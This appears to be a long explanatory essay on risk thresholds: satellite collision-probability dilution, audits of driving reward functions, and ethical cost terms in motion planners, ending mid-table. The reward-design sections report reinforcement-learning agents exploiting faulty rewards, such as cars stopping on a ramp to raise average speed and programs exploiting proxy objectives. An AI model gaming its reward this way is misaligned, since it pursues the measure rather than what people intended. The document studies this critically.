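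Analysts picture the encounter on a flat plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. They replace the two objects with a circle whose radius, R, is the sum of their radii. They also combine the tracking errors into one bell-shaped distribution, centred on the predicted miss. The probability of collision is the share of that distribution that falls inside the circle. If the error is the same in every direction and much larger than the circle, the formula is approximately:

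P = (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−D² / 2σ²)

Here D is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the error along each axis. For a combined radius of 20 metres, a predicted miss of 1 km and a σ of 1 km, P is about 0.00012.

That is just enough to justify a maneuver under NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026), which recommends a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Cautious missions can use 1 in 100,000. The maneuver should reduce the probability of a collision to about a thirtieth of the threshold.

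SpaceX (2026), in a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, gives a collision-probability threshold of 3 in 10 million for maneuvering its Starlink satellites, along with extra criteria based on miss distance. The satellites made 207,152 maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. First-generation satellites averaged about 36 maneuvers a year each, and second-generation satellites about 46. Peter de Selding of Space Intel Report put the total for the previous six months at 148,696.

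Each avoidance maneuver uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's life, as Victoria Bela notes in the South China Morning Post. Hejduk and colleagues add that a thruster may stick and that scientific data is lost until the satellite returns to its proper orbit. A maneuver can also create a new close approach with another object, and two operators who both move without consulting each other may steer their satellites toward each other. Operators can use less fuel by acting early, but most close approaches turn out to be harmless once better tracking data arrives, so operators who act early make more unnecessary maneuvers.

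A threshold can be read as the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. If a maneuver removes nearly all the risk, that probability is the cost of the maneuver divided by the cost of a collision. If a collision costs 100 million dollars, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a maneuver costs 10,000 dollars, and SpaceX's threshold implies that it costs 30 dollars. NASA derives its figure differently. The handbook says that the threshold depends on the operator's tolerance for risk and on how many conjunctions the operator can handle. SpaceX can handle a great many because, as Space.com reports, its satellites start avoidance maneuvers autonomously.

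### How bad tracking saves fuel

Suppose the tracking data predict a direct hit between two objects with a combined radius R of 20 metres. The predicted miss distance D is zero, so the probability of a collision is about R² / 2σ² and depends only on σ, the size of the error. The table applies each threshold without any extra rules about miss distance.

| Tracking error (σ) | Probability of collision | Threshold 1 in 10,000 | Threshold 1 in 100,000 | Threshold 3 in 10 million |
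|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.02 | Move | Move | Move |
| 1 km | 0.0002 | Move | Move | Move |
| 3 km | 0.00002 | Stay | Move | Move |
| 10 km | 0.000002 | Stay | Stay | Move |
| 30 km | 0.0000002 | Stay | Stay | Stay |

At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the planner moves the satellite when the error is 1 km but saves its fuel when the error is 10 km, even though the satellite is no safer. Analysts call this effect dilution, because a larger error spreads the same probability over a wider area and leaves less of it inside the circle. A higher penalty for collisions lowers the threshold, but a large enough error will still bring the probability below it.

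For a predicted near miss, the calculated probability of a collision first rises as tracking improves, peaks when the position error is about 0.7 times the miss distance, and then falls steeply. A low probability can therefore mean either that the objects will almost certainly miss each other or that their positions are very uncertain.

Understating the error can also hide a danger. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "unrealistic or overly optimistic" error estimates. In the earlier example, with a predicted miss of 1 km and a true error of 1 km, the probability was 0.00012. If an operator published an error of 200 metres instead, the calculated probability would fall to about 0.00000002, below even SpaceX's threshold.

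### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution reveals a basic fault in using probability this way. They distinguish randomness in the world from ignorance about it. If a satellite on a collision course fired a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push really would make a collision less likely. Recalculating the satellite's path from worse data doesn't change where it will go.

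At the time of the study, NASA treated collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. The study found that this threshold would warn an operator of 91.2 per cent of impending head-on collisions when the tracking error is 10 times the objects' combined radius. The figure falls to 64.8 per cent at 20 times the radius and to zero above about 34 times. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, an operator would therefore receive no warning if the error exceeded about 170 metres.

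For a head-on collision, the share of missed warnings is roughly the threshold divided by the highest probability the data could produce. When the error is 10 times the radius, that highest probability is about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.00044 gives a share of about 9 per cent. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 predictions of a true direct hit with the same ratio of error to radius. In 2 per cent of them, the calculated probability was below 1 in 10,000. An operator who took that threshold to mean one missed collision in 10,000 would underestimate the rate of missed collisions by a factor of 200.

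The false confidence theorem generalises the point. It applies when someone uses noisy data to estimate a fixed quantity and expresses the result as an ordinary continuous probability distribution. For any level of belief short of certainty, such as 99.9 per cent, there is a false claim about the quantity that will almost always receive at least that much belief.

The proof starts with a tiny region around the true value. Because the region is so small, the distribution will almost always place very little probability inside it. Probabilities must add up to one, so nearly all the belief goes to the false claim that the true value lies outside the region.

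Most such claims don't matter in practice, since nobody needs to know whether a satellite is within a millimetre of a particular point. In a conjunction, however, the small region is the collision circle, and the false claim is that the satellites will miss. Balch and colleagues conclude that it is not generally safe to calculate the probability of a non-random event. They propose that operators draw a region of uncertainty around each object and maneuver whenever the two regions overlap.

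### What the conjunction analysts replied

Hejduk and colleagues, who worked on NASA's conjunction analysis, accept that a diluted probability does not show a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has evidence that they are far apart. Hejduk and colleagues still recommend treating a diluted probability like any other, because they think operators should require positive evidence of danger before they maneuver.

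They argue partly from their estimate that about 95 per cent of the debris able to disable a satellite is too small to track, so operators already face far more risk than they can avoid. That argument is weak, because avoiding a tracked object is just as useful when there are untracked ones nearby.

The argument about the maneuvers is stronger. When a direct hit is predicted, a satellite has to shift its predicted path by about 2.6 times the tracking error to cut the probability of a collision thirtyfold. That is 2.6 km when the error is 1 km and 26 km when it is 10 km. A planner that responds to poor tracking by moving must therefore spend much more fuel on each maneuver, usually to avoid an object that would have missed anyway.

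The workload figures also count against the overlap rule. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, examined conjunctions of NASA-supported satellites from October 2018 to December 2023. They counted how many would call for action one day before closest approach:

| Events per satellite per year | 600–800 km altitude | 350–500 km altitude |
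|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Extra events in which dilution could hide such a probability | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Overlap with the region of uncertainty | 78 | 247 |

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The probability of collision estimates how likely a crash is, given the data, while Balch and colleagues ask how likely a warning is, given that a crash is coming. Suppose an operator ignores a million conjunctions, each with a collision probability of 2 in a million. If the probabilities are accurate, the operator will lose about two satellites and avoid a million maneuvers. That may be a reasonable trade, even with no warning of either collision. But the probabilities are accurate only under certain assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the standard formula gives a probability of collision only if every relative position was equally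 likely before the tracking data arrived.

### Other ways to decide

One alternative, which the analyst Salvatore Alfano proposed in 2005, is to recalculate the probability with smaller and smaller errors and use the highest result. In one archived case that Hejduk and colleagues describe, this raised the probability from 0.0000007 to 0.00046, enough to call for a maneuver. In 2019 they feared that a new radar would detect so many more objects that the method would become unworkable. The later figures are more encouraging, and Hejduk and Snow judged that operators could probably handle the extra events in the second row of the table.

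NASA recommends a simpler safeguard, maneuvering whenever the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius. This rule would move the satellite in every row of the direct-hit example, but it seldom helps when tracking is poor. With an error of 10 km, the predicted miss for a true direct hit would be within 20 metres only about twice in a million times.

Carpenter and colleagues start by assuming that a collision is coming and ask whether the data are good enough to rule it out. They calculate how often tracking errors alone would produce a predicted miss at least as large as the one observed. For a small object and an equal error in every direction, the answer is roughly exp(−D² / 2σ²), which is the formula for the probability of collision without the factor that causes dilution. For a predicted direct hit, the result is 1 however bad the tracking is, so the planner always moves the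 spacecraft in that case.

Fuel use is again the difficulty. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the planner moves the spacecraft unless the predicted miss distance is more than 4.3 times the error, which is 43 km when the error is 10 km. A looser cut-off of 1 in 20 reduces this to 24 km. Even so, Carpenter and colleagues report that their method misses fewer collisions than the standard one for the same rate of false alarms. Hejduk, a co-author, had defended the standard probability in 2019 and 2024. NASA's 2026 handbook still recommends the standard probability but allows operators to choose a more conservative method.

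Hejduk and Snow suggest comparing methods by their effect on a satellite's lifetime risk. In their example, a satellite has a lifetime collision risk of 0.0004 from trackable objects, and the operator's method catches 90 per cent of impending collisions, which leaves a risk of 0.00004. If the overlap rule caught all the rest and the satellite flew for five years at 600 to 800 km, the rule would require about 385 extra maneuvers at the rates in the table, or nearly 10 million for each collision prevented. SpaceX's threshold implies a limit of about 3.3 million maneuvers per collision prevented.

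## Automated driving: published reward functions put to the test

Satellite operators such as SpaceX publish the collision probability at which they will use fuel to move a satellite. Researchers who train driving software rarely publish such a figure, but anyone can calculate one from their reward functions. Knox and colleagues did so in an audit of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. None of the nine reward functions they could test this way required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager.

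The 19 papers included every one that Knox and colleagues found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked ten for closer study. Only one of these fully described the car's task, and the others left out details such as the length of a time step or the events that ended a drive, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers. These are rewards, not costs, so a higher score is better.

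### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues organised the audit as eight checks that a designer can run on any reward or cost function.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people have | All 9 reward functions |
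| Loopholes | A trained car that behaves badly because it pays | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something people care about | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms for the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward that make a program learn better | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

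A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. For instance, a reward function with one term for collisions and another for repair bills penalizes the same damage twice. To cover harms that designers fail to list, some researchers propose a general penalty on a machine's impact on its surroundings, but Knox and colleagues think this could cause the same problems as reward shaping.

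### Rewards for a way of driving

A car that earns a reward only on arrival may practise for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, a practice called reward shaping. The reward functions in the audited papers penalised straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on. One rewarded overtaking.

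The standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want the machine to achieve, and not to add rewards or penalties as hints about how to achieve it. Such hints can do harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One team rewarded a simulated racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and reported that this was partly why the car failed to find the fastest line.

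Some forms of reward shaping do not change which behaviour scores best. One method gives every position on the road a value and adds each change in that value to the car's score. The car gains points as it approaches its destination and loses them if it turns back, so it gains nothing by driving in circles. With a plain bonus for every metre driven, the car could raise its score by circling.

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Most also judged their trained cars by measures other than the reward. If such a car crashed often, readers could not easily tell whether it had learned badly or had learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

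### A crash or a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive but easy to say which of two is worse. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car, then calculated both scores from the published formulas. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. The table lists three of those seven, followed by the two that scored the parked car higher.

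| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in simulated towns (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a two-level planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Knox and colleagues list a value of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but this omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, which their own description of the formula includes. Adding it gives −2,342, and only this value reproduces the results they report for that paper.

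The reward functions in the first three tasks give the car points for distance or time on the road, and their crash penalties are too small to matter. The 2017 function gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, the same amount the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. In the roundabout task, the car loses 10 points in a crash, which it can regain by driving one metre.

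All three functions still score a safe arrival above a crash, so a car that can easily finish its trip has good reason to avoid crashing. The fault matters when the car can't finish. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of an obstacle blocking the road. A human driver would wait, but the car may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a crash. At the roundabout, the car loses one point for each second it waits. A car stuck for a whole 50-second episode loses 50 points if it waits and about 11 if it crashes at once.

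### The crash rate a reward function accepts

The two functions that rank the drives correctly may still accept far too much risk. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. With p for the probability of arriving safely, it satisfies:

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

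Rearranging gives the number of safe arrivals that make up for one crash:

arrivals per crash = (score(parked) − score(crash)) / (score(arrival) − score(parked))

Suppose an arrival scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −90. Nine arrivals then make up for one crash, so driving is acceptable at a success rate of 90 per cent. If each trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 9.5 km per crash. Making the crash score more negative raises the standard in proportion:

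| Crash score | Success rate needed | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | 90% | 9.5 km |
| −1,000 | 99% | about 100 km |
| −20,000 | 99.95% | about 2,000 km |
| −10,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000,000 km |

The distance required per crash also depends on the score for staying parked. With a crash score of −90, it falls from 9.5 km to 6.2 km if the designer takes away 5 points for failing to set off.

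By this method, the acceptable crash rate is one per 1.02 km under the crowd task's reward function and one per 0.11 km under the intersection task's. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. The acceptable rate under the stricter function is still about 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

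Crashes per kilometre is a harsh measure here, because the trips were only 40 and 20 metres long and consisted almost entirely of difficult driving. Police records also omit many minor collisions. But the reward functions do little better when crashes are counted per trip. The crowd task's function allows one crash for every 25 safe trips, and the intersection task's function allows one for every five.

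### Would a large penalty keep the car parked?

Designers have a practical reason for small crash penalties. A program crashes often early in training, and if the penalty is large enough, staying parked scores better than driving, so the program may stop driving and never improve. With the scores above, a program that completes half its trips averages −40 by driving and 0 by staying parked. If the crash penalty were only 5 points, driving would average 2.5 and the program would keep practising.

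Knox and colleagues reply that this is an argument about training, whereas the reward function should describe the task. The danger of a crash does not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the program improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping and does not affect which behavior finally scores best.

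The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues had not tested it and list it as future work. Large numbers also cause problems, and *Text-to-Drive* (2024), in which a language model writes rewards for simulated drivers, instructs the model to avoid them and keep the total between −1 and 1. And if a program crashes only about once per million kilometres, it would take many millions of simulated kilometres to determine whether a change had made it safer.

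### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions. All eight wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied.

The engineers who developed ACAS X also revised their costs after seeing the results, but they judged every version by the same measures of safety and disruption, which were separate from the costs. Knox and colleagues accept revisions like these, where a designer notices that the reward function misdescribes the task and corrects it. They object when a designer changes the reward function because a particular program has trouble learning from it. The changed function may suit only that program, in the situations where the designer tested it.

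Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this suspicion with a small computer game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer sets only four rewards, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise describes the aim exactly.

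They first compared 5,196 reward functions under different settings of the learning program, such as how heavily it discounted future rewards. The ranking of the functions under one setting was almost unrelated to their ranking under another. One function scored at least four times as high with one discount as with another.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, then had an hour to produce the best agent they could. In 53 per cent of cases, the reward function failed to describe the task for at least some positions of the food and water. All but one participant added shaping, although every available program could learn without it.

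The most common mistake was to rate how good each state was and overlook that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water and drinking. If it goes for food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step. The best strategy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks reasonable on its own.

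Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted, meaning that they rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard learning programs. This result is weaker than the others because "clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 games, or four steps out of 200 in each game. They recommend that designers write two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the program learn it, but this advice does not depend on the overfitting result.

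Language models can now carry out the trial and error of reward design themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it and revises the function based on the results. Most of the functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Of 67 programs trained to control a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Two human raters, a very small sample, judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with a plainly dangerous force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

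### When a wrong weight does harm

Hand-tuned weights are almost certain to be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much damage a wrong weight does. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards, four of which had the right terms but a wrong weight. In three of those four, larger programs did no worse on the true objective. In the fourth, a traffic simulation, the penalty for changing lanes was too low, and larger programs scored higher on the faulty reward but worse on the true objective of short commutes and smooth driving.

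The other five rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of those five led to worse results. This group includes the case in which cars stopped on the ramp to keep average speed high. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that designers should worry first about what they measure.

Training time mattered as well as size. In an Atari game, underweighting the penalty for jerky movement did no harm as programs grew, but it did when Pan and colleagues trained one for longer. The faulty reward and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. This makes it riskier to design reward functions by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually tune a reward function with short training runs and then train the final program for much longer. A weight that caused no trouble in the short runs may do so in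 the long one.

Comparing the faulty reward with the true one beforehand gives little warning. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were strongly correlated even when the program ended up exploiting the difference. The researchers also tried to detect bad programs by comparing each program's actions with those of a smaller program that people had already checked, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tests.

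### Money as a common unit

Weights are hard to set partly because the terms come in different units. Knox and colleagues tried to write three terms for a self-driving taxi and found a problem with each. For progress, they considered the share of the route completed. But by that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though they much preferred the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Passengers' ratings are biased, and it might be better to observe whether people use the service again.

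Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that designers can add them without weights. The score of a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. Where an outcome has no market price, designers could use what people are willing to pay for it, as governments do with the value of a statistical life. They knew of no one who had trained a car this way.

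The main advantage of stating penalties in dollars is that other people can check them. An outsider can dispute a crash penalty of 14.2 million dollars but has little basis for disputing a penalty of 50 points. Dollar penalties do not determine how safe the car should be, however. If a 1 km trip is worth 10 dollars and a death costs 14.2 million, driving scores better than staying parked as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 1.42 million trips. Human drivers in the United States have a far lower death rate, and a regulator would probably compare the car with them.

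A price list can also leave out harms. Pan and colleagues trained programs to give insulin to simulated diabetics and rewarded them for lowering the patient's health risk. They defined the true aim as low cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger programs reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure. The total left out the patient's suffering during an emergency, and if it had included a price for that, the larger programs might have done better than the smaller ones.

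### Reward functions since the audit

In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most reward functions for driving still added up their terms, either without weights or with weights set by hand. The simplest gave the same penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None of the functions included fuel or other running costs. The only method they found for validating a reward function was the eight checks, some of which they called impractical to do by hand.

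Newer functions often have larger crash penalties, but the other terms tend to outweigh them. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 200 points for a crash, about what the car gains in 25 time steps at its target speed, but it also subtracts another 200 for every step in which a collision is close. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a base crash penalty of 5, equal to the reward for passing 20 waypoints, and a penalty of 3.5 for needless idling. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash. On those two scores alone, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked if more than a third of trips succeed.

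Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a reward function to avoid the crash into the obstacle. They removed the penalty for running out of time, so the car can wait as long as it needs to. They also added a penalty, which grows with the danger, for coming too close to other vehicles, and gave higher-priority terms larger weights. In simulated intersections, collision rates were 21 per cent lower on average than with other rewards.

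Even this function would probably fail the indifference check. An arrival scores up to 1 and a crash at top speed scores −1, so on the final scores alone, one arrival can offset one crash. The team tuned the weight on these scores by experiment, but the same weight multiplies both, so changing it doesn't change their ratio.

Some recent designers deliberately include careless drivers in their simulations. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), many copies of a program drive among each other, each with a randomly chosen crash penalty, so that the traffic contains a variety of drivers. For a crash at 10 metres per second, the penalty ranges from zero to the reward for eight waypoints. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also draws its penalties at random, with a maximum at the same speed of about four times the reward for reaching a goal. Both designs keep a reward for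 following the lane, the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues criticised. A low indifference point would be a fault in a car on the road, but it is acceptable in a simulated driver meant to drive badly.

The reward function in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies many of the terms that other functions add. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. Within each stretch, it multiplies the car's progress by factors for safety, comfort and keeping to the route, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress. If the car crashes or leaves the road, the whole stretch scores −5, so progress made just beforehand cannot offset the penalty. The car still keeps its reward from earlier stretches.

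Researchers have also begun to automate the checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes software that examines a reward function before training. It searches for situations in which, for example, gains elsewhere make up for a loss of safety, and shows the designer each one it finds. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison between a crash and a parked car into a general measure of how well a reward function's preferences match a person's. The measure can mislead designers if the preferences people give do not reflect what they really believe.

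## Automated driving: adding ethical principles to the cost

A crash penalty sets how much risk a car takes, but not who bears it. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, so every planner divides risk between people, even if its designers never thought about fairness. Several research teams have therefore written ethical principles into the cost function. Some of the resulting formulas can reward a car for endangering people, even though the principles behind them sound reasonable.

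### Duties as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, match two parts of a planner with two schools of ethics. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. A hard constraint resembles deontology, which holds that people have duties whatever the results. Their basic car has no ethics at all and simply keeps to its path and steers smoothly:

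J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

A designer could add a cost term for the injuries each trajectory would cause. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that this would work alone, partly because a car's sensors reveal too little about the people around it. Minimising injuries can also create bad incentives. Gerdes and Thornton cite Goodall's example of a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. If cars did this routinely, they would discourage people from wearing helmets.

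Gerdes and Thornton propose three duties instead. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would violate the first duty. It should not hit anything else, unless avoiding the object would violate one of the first two. To apply these duties, the car needs to recognise only what kind of object is ahead. In normal driving, the duties are hard constraints. When no possible movement satisfies all of them, the software turns them into soft constraints, with the largest penalty for hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

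These rules are stated in terms of collisions rather than injuries. As worded, they require the car to hit an oncoming lorry at speed if the only alternative is to brush against a pedestrian at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes give a worse result than a calculation based on injuries would, and think society might accept this in return for clear priorities.

They would treat traffic law mostly as a cost, although it looks like an obvious fourth duty. Human drivers roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the limit and cross a double yellow line to get around a parked van. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely.

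In one simulation, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle in its lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the drivers behind it. If crossing the line has only a modest cost, as it might in a passing zone, the car goes around on the left when no traffic is coming. Where passing is dangerous, the designers can keep that cost high and let the car use the shoulder.

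### A planner that estimates injuries

The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) estimates how badly each person might be hurt, an approach that Gerdes and Thornton avoided. It then works in four steps.

The planner first generates many trajectories that end at different speeds and positions across the road. It plans two seconds ahead, because looking further took more computing time without much benefit (Geisslinger, 2024, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*). For each trajectory, it calculates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. A person's risk varies along the trajectory,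 and the planner uses the highest value.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury or worse. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity:

Δv = (other party's mass / combined mass) × relative speed

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The last constant depends on which side of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender and property damage, and declined to rank death against lifelong disability. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the formula and lists values of 4.457 for c₀ and 0.177 for c₁. Without the adjustment for side or rear impacts, these values give a harm of 0.06 at a Δv of 10 metres per second and 0.49 at 25.

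The formula is unreliable when Δv is small, giving a harm of about 0.01 even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because no collision has a Δv of exactly zero. But if a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist at 10 metres per second, the car's velocity changes by only 0.6 metres per second, and the formula still gives the car's passengers a 1.3 per cent chance of serious injury. This slightly overstates the danger to them in the crashes where the cyclist is at greatest risk.

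In the second step, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, certain to collide on current predictions, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then considers only the trajectories in the best level that contains any. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds the maximum risk and staying behind does not, the car stays behind, no matter how much time it loses.

The third step gives each remaining trajectory a cost. For valid trajectories, the cost is the sum of terms for risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is valid, the planner counts only risk. In the fourth step, the car starts along the trajectory with the lowest cost, and a moment later the planner begins again.

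### Four principles, four terms

The risk part of the cost has four terms:

risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × equality + w₃ × worst-off − w₁ × responsibility

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of everyone's risk |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between two people, over all pairs |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
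| Responsibility | Each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility r, from 0 to just under 1, then added up |

The responsibility term reduces the weight of people who create the danger, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule. Drivers also get a small r simply because their vehicles are heavy and fast. One preprint repeats the total-risk term where the responsibility term should be, which would cancel total risk. This is a misprint, since the responsibility term is the one described in the text, and the version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the formula given here.

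Suppose an automated car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. The automated car can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide towards the oncoming car. Nobody has broken a rule, and for simplicity every r is zero. Each risk below is a probability multiplied by a harm, and γ is 4.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 | 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060 |
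| Cyclist's risk | 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.0090 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0032 | 0.0040 |
| Equality term | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |
| Worst-off term | 0.0081 | 0.0016 |
| Cost with all weights at 1 | 0.0173 | 0.0096 |

The car swings wide when all three weights are equal and passes close to the cyclist when only total risk counts. With the other two weights at 1, it switches to the close pass when the weight on total risk reaches about 10.6.

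The power γ acts as a further weight. Geisslinger introduced it because harms are much larger numbers than risks, which are harms multiplied by a small probability. The choice changes at a weight of 3.3 when γ is 6 and at about 128 when γ is 1. A public debate about the three weights would therefore settle little unless it also covered γ.

The maximum acceptable risk can also determine which pass the car makes before the planner compares any costs. A limit of 0.005 on the passenger's risk alone would rule out the wide pass and send the car close to the cyclist, whereas a limit of 0.0075 on everyone's risk would rule out the close pass.

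### Where the formulas go wrong

The equality term can reward a planner for making someone less safe. Suppose a careless version of the wide pass raises the cyclist's risk to 0.0060, again from a probability of 0.03 and a harm of 0.20, and makes nobody safer. All three people now face the same risk, so the equality term falls to zero. The total cost falls from 0.0096 to 0.0076, so the planner ranks the careless version above the original.

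This problem does not depend on the numbers in the example. With n road users, adding a little risk to the safest person raises the total-risk term by 1/n of that amount and lowers the equality term by 2/n. Adding that risk therefore lowers the planner's weighted sum whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk, as it is when the weights are equal. Philosophers call the general problem levelling down.

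The worst-off term has a different fault: it ignores probability. Suppose the wide pass carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a harm of 0.9. That chance raises the worst-off term from 0.0016 to 0.66. With equal weights, the car then passes close to the cyclist instead, accepting a risk of 0.009 to avoid one 10,000 times smaller.

The responsibility term, as both preprints give it, has a fault that is easier to repair. The planner divides the total-risk term by the number of road users, n, but does not divide the responsibility term. Together, the two terms multiply each person's risk by (1/n − r). With three road users and an r of 0.5 for a cyclist who broke a rule, that factor is about −0.17, so the terms reward the planner for putting the cyclist in more danger. With 20 road users, any r above 0.05 has this effect.

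Geisslinger and colleagues gave the two terms the same weight so that the planner would never choose to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit. Dividing both terms by n would achieve this. The missing division may just be a misprint in the formula.

Geisslinger accepts that each principle fails on its own and gives an example of this for each of the first three. Each example involves two people and two options.

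| Principle | Option it selects | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
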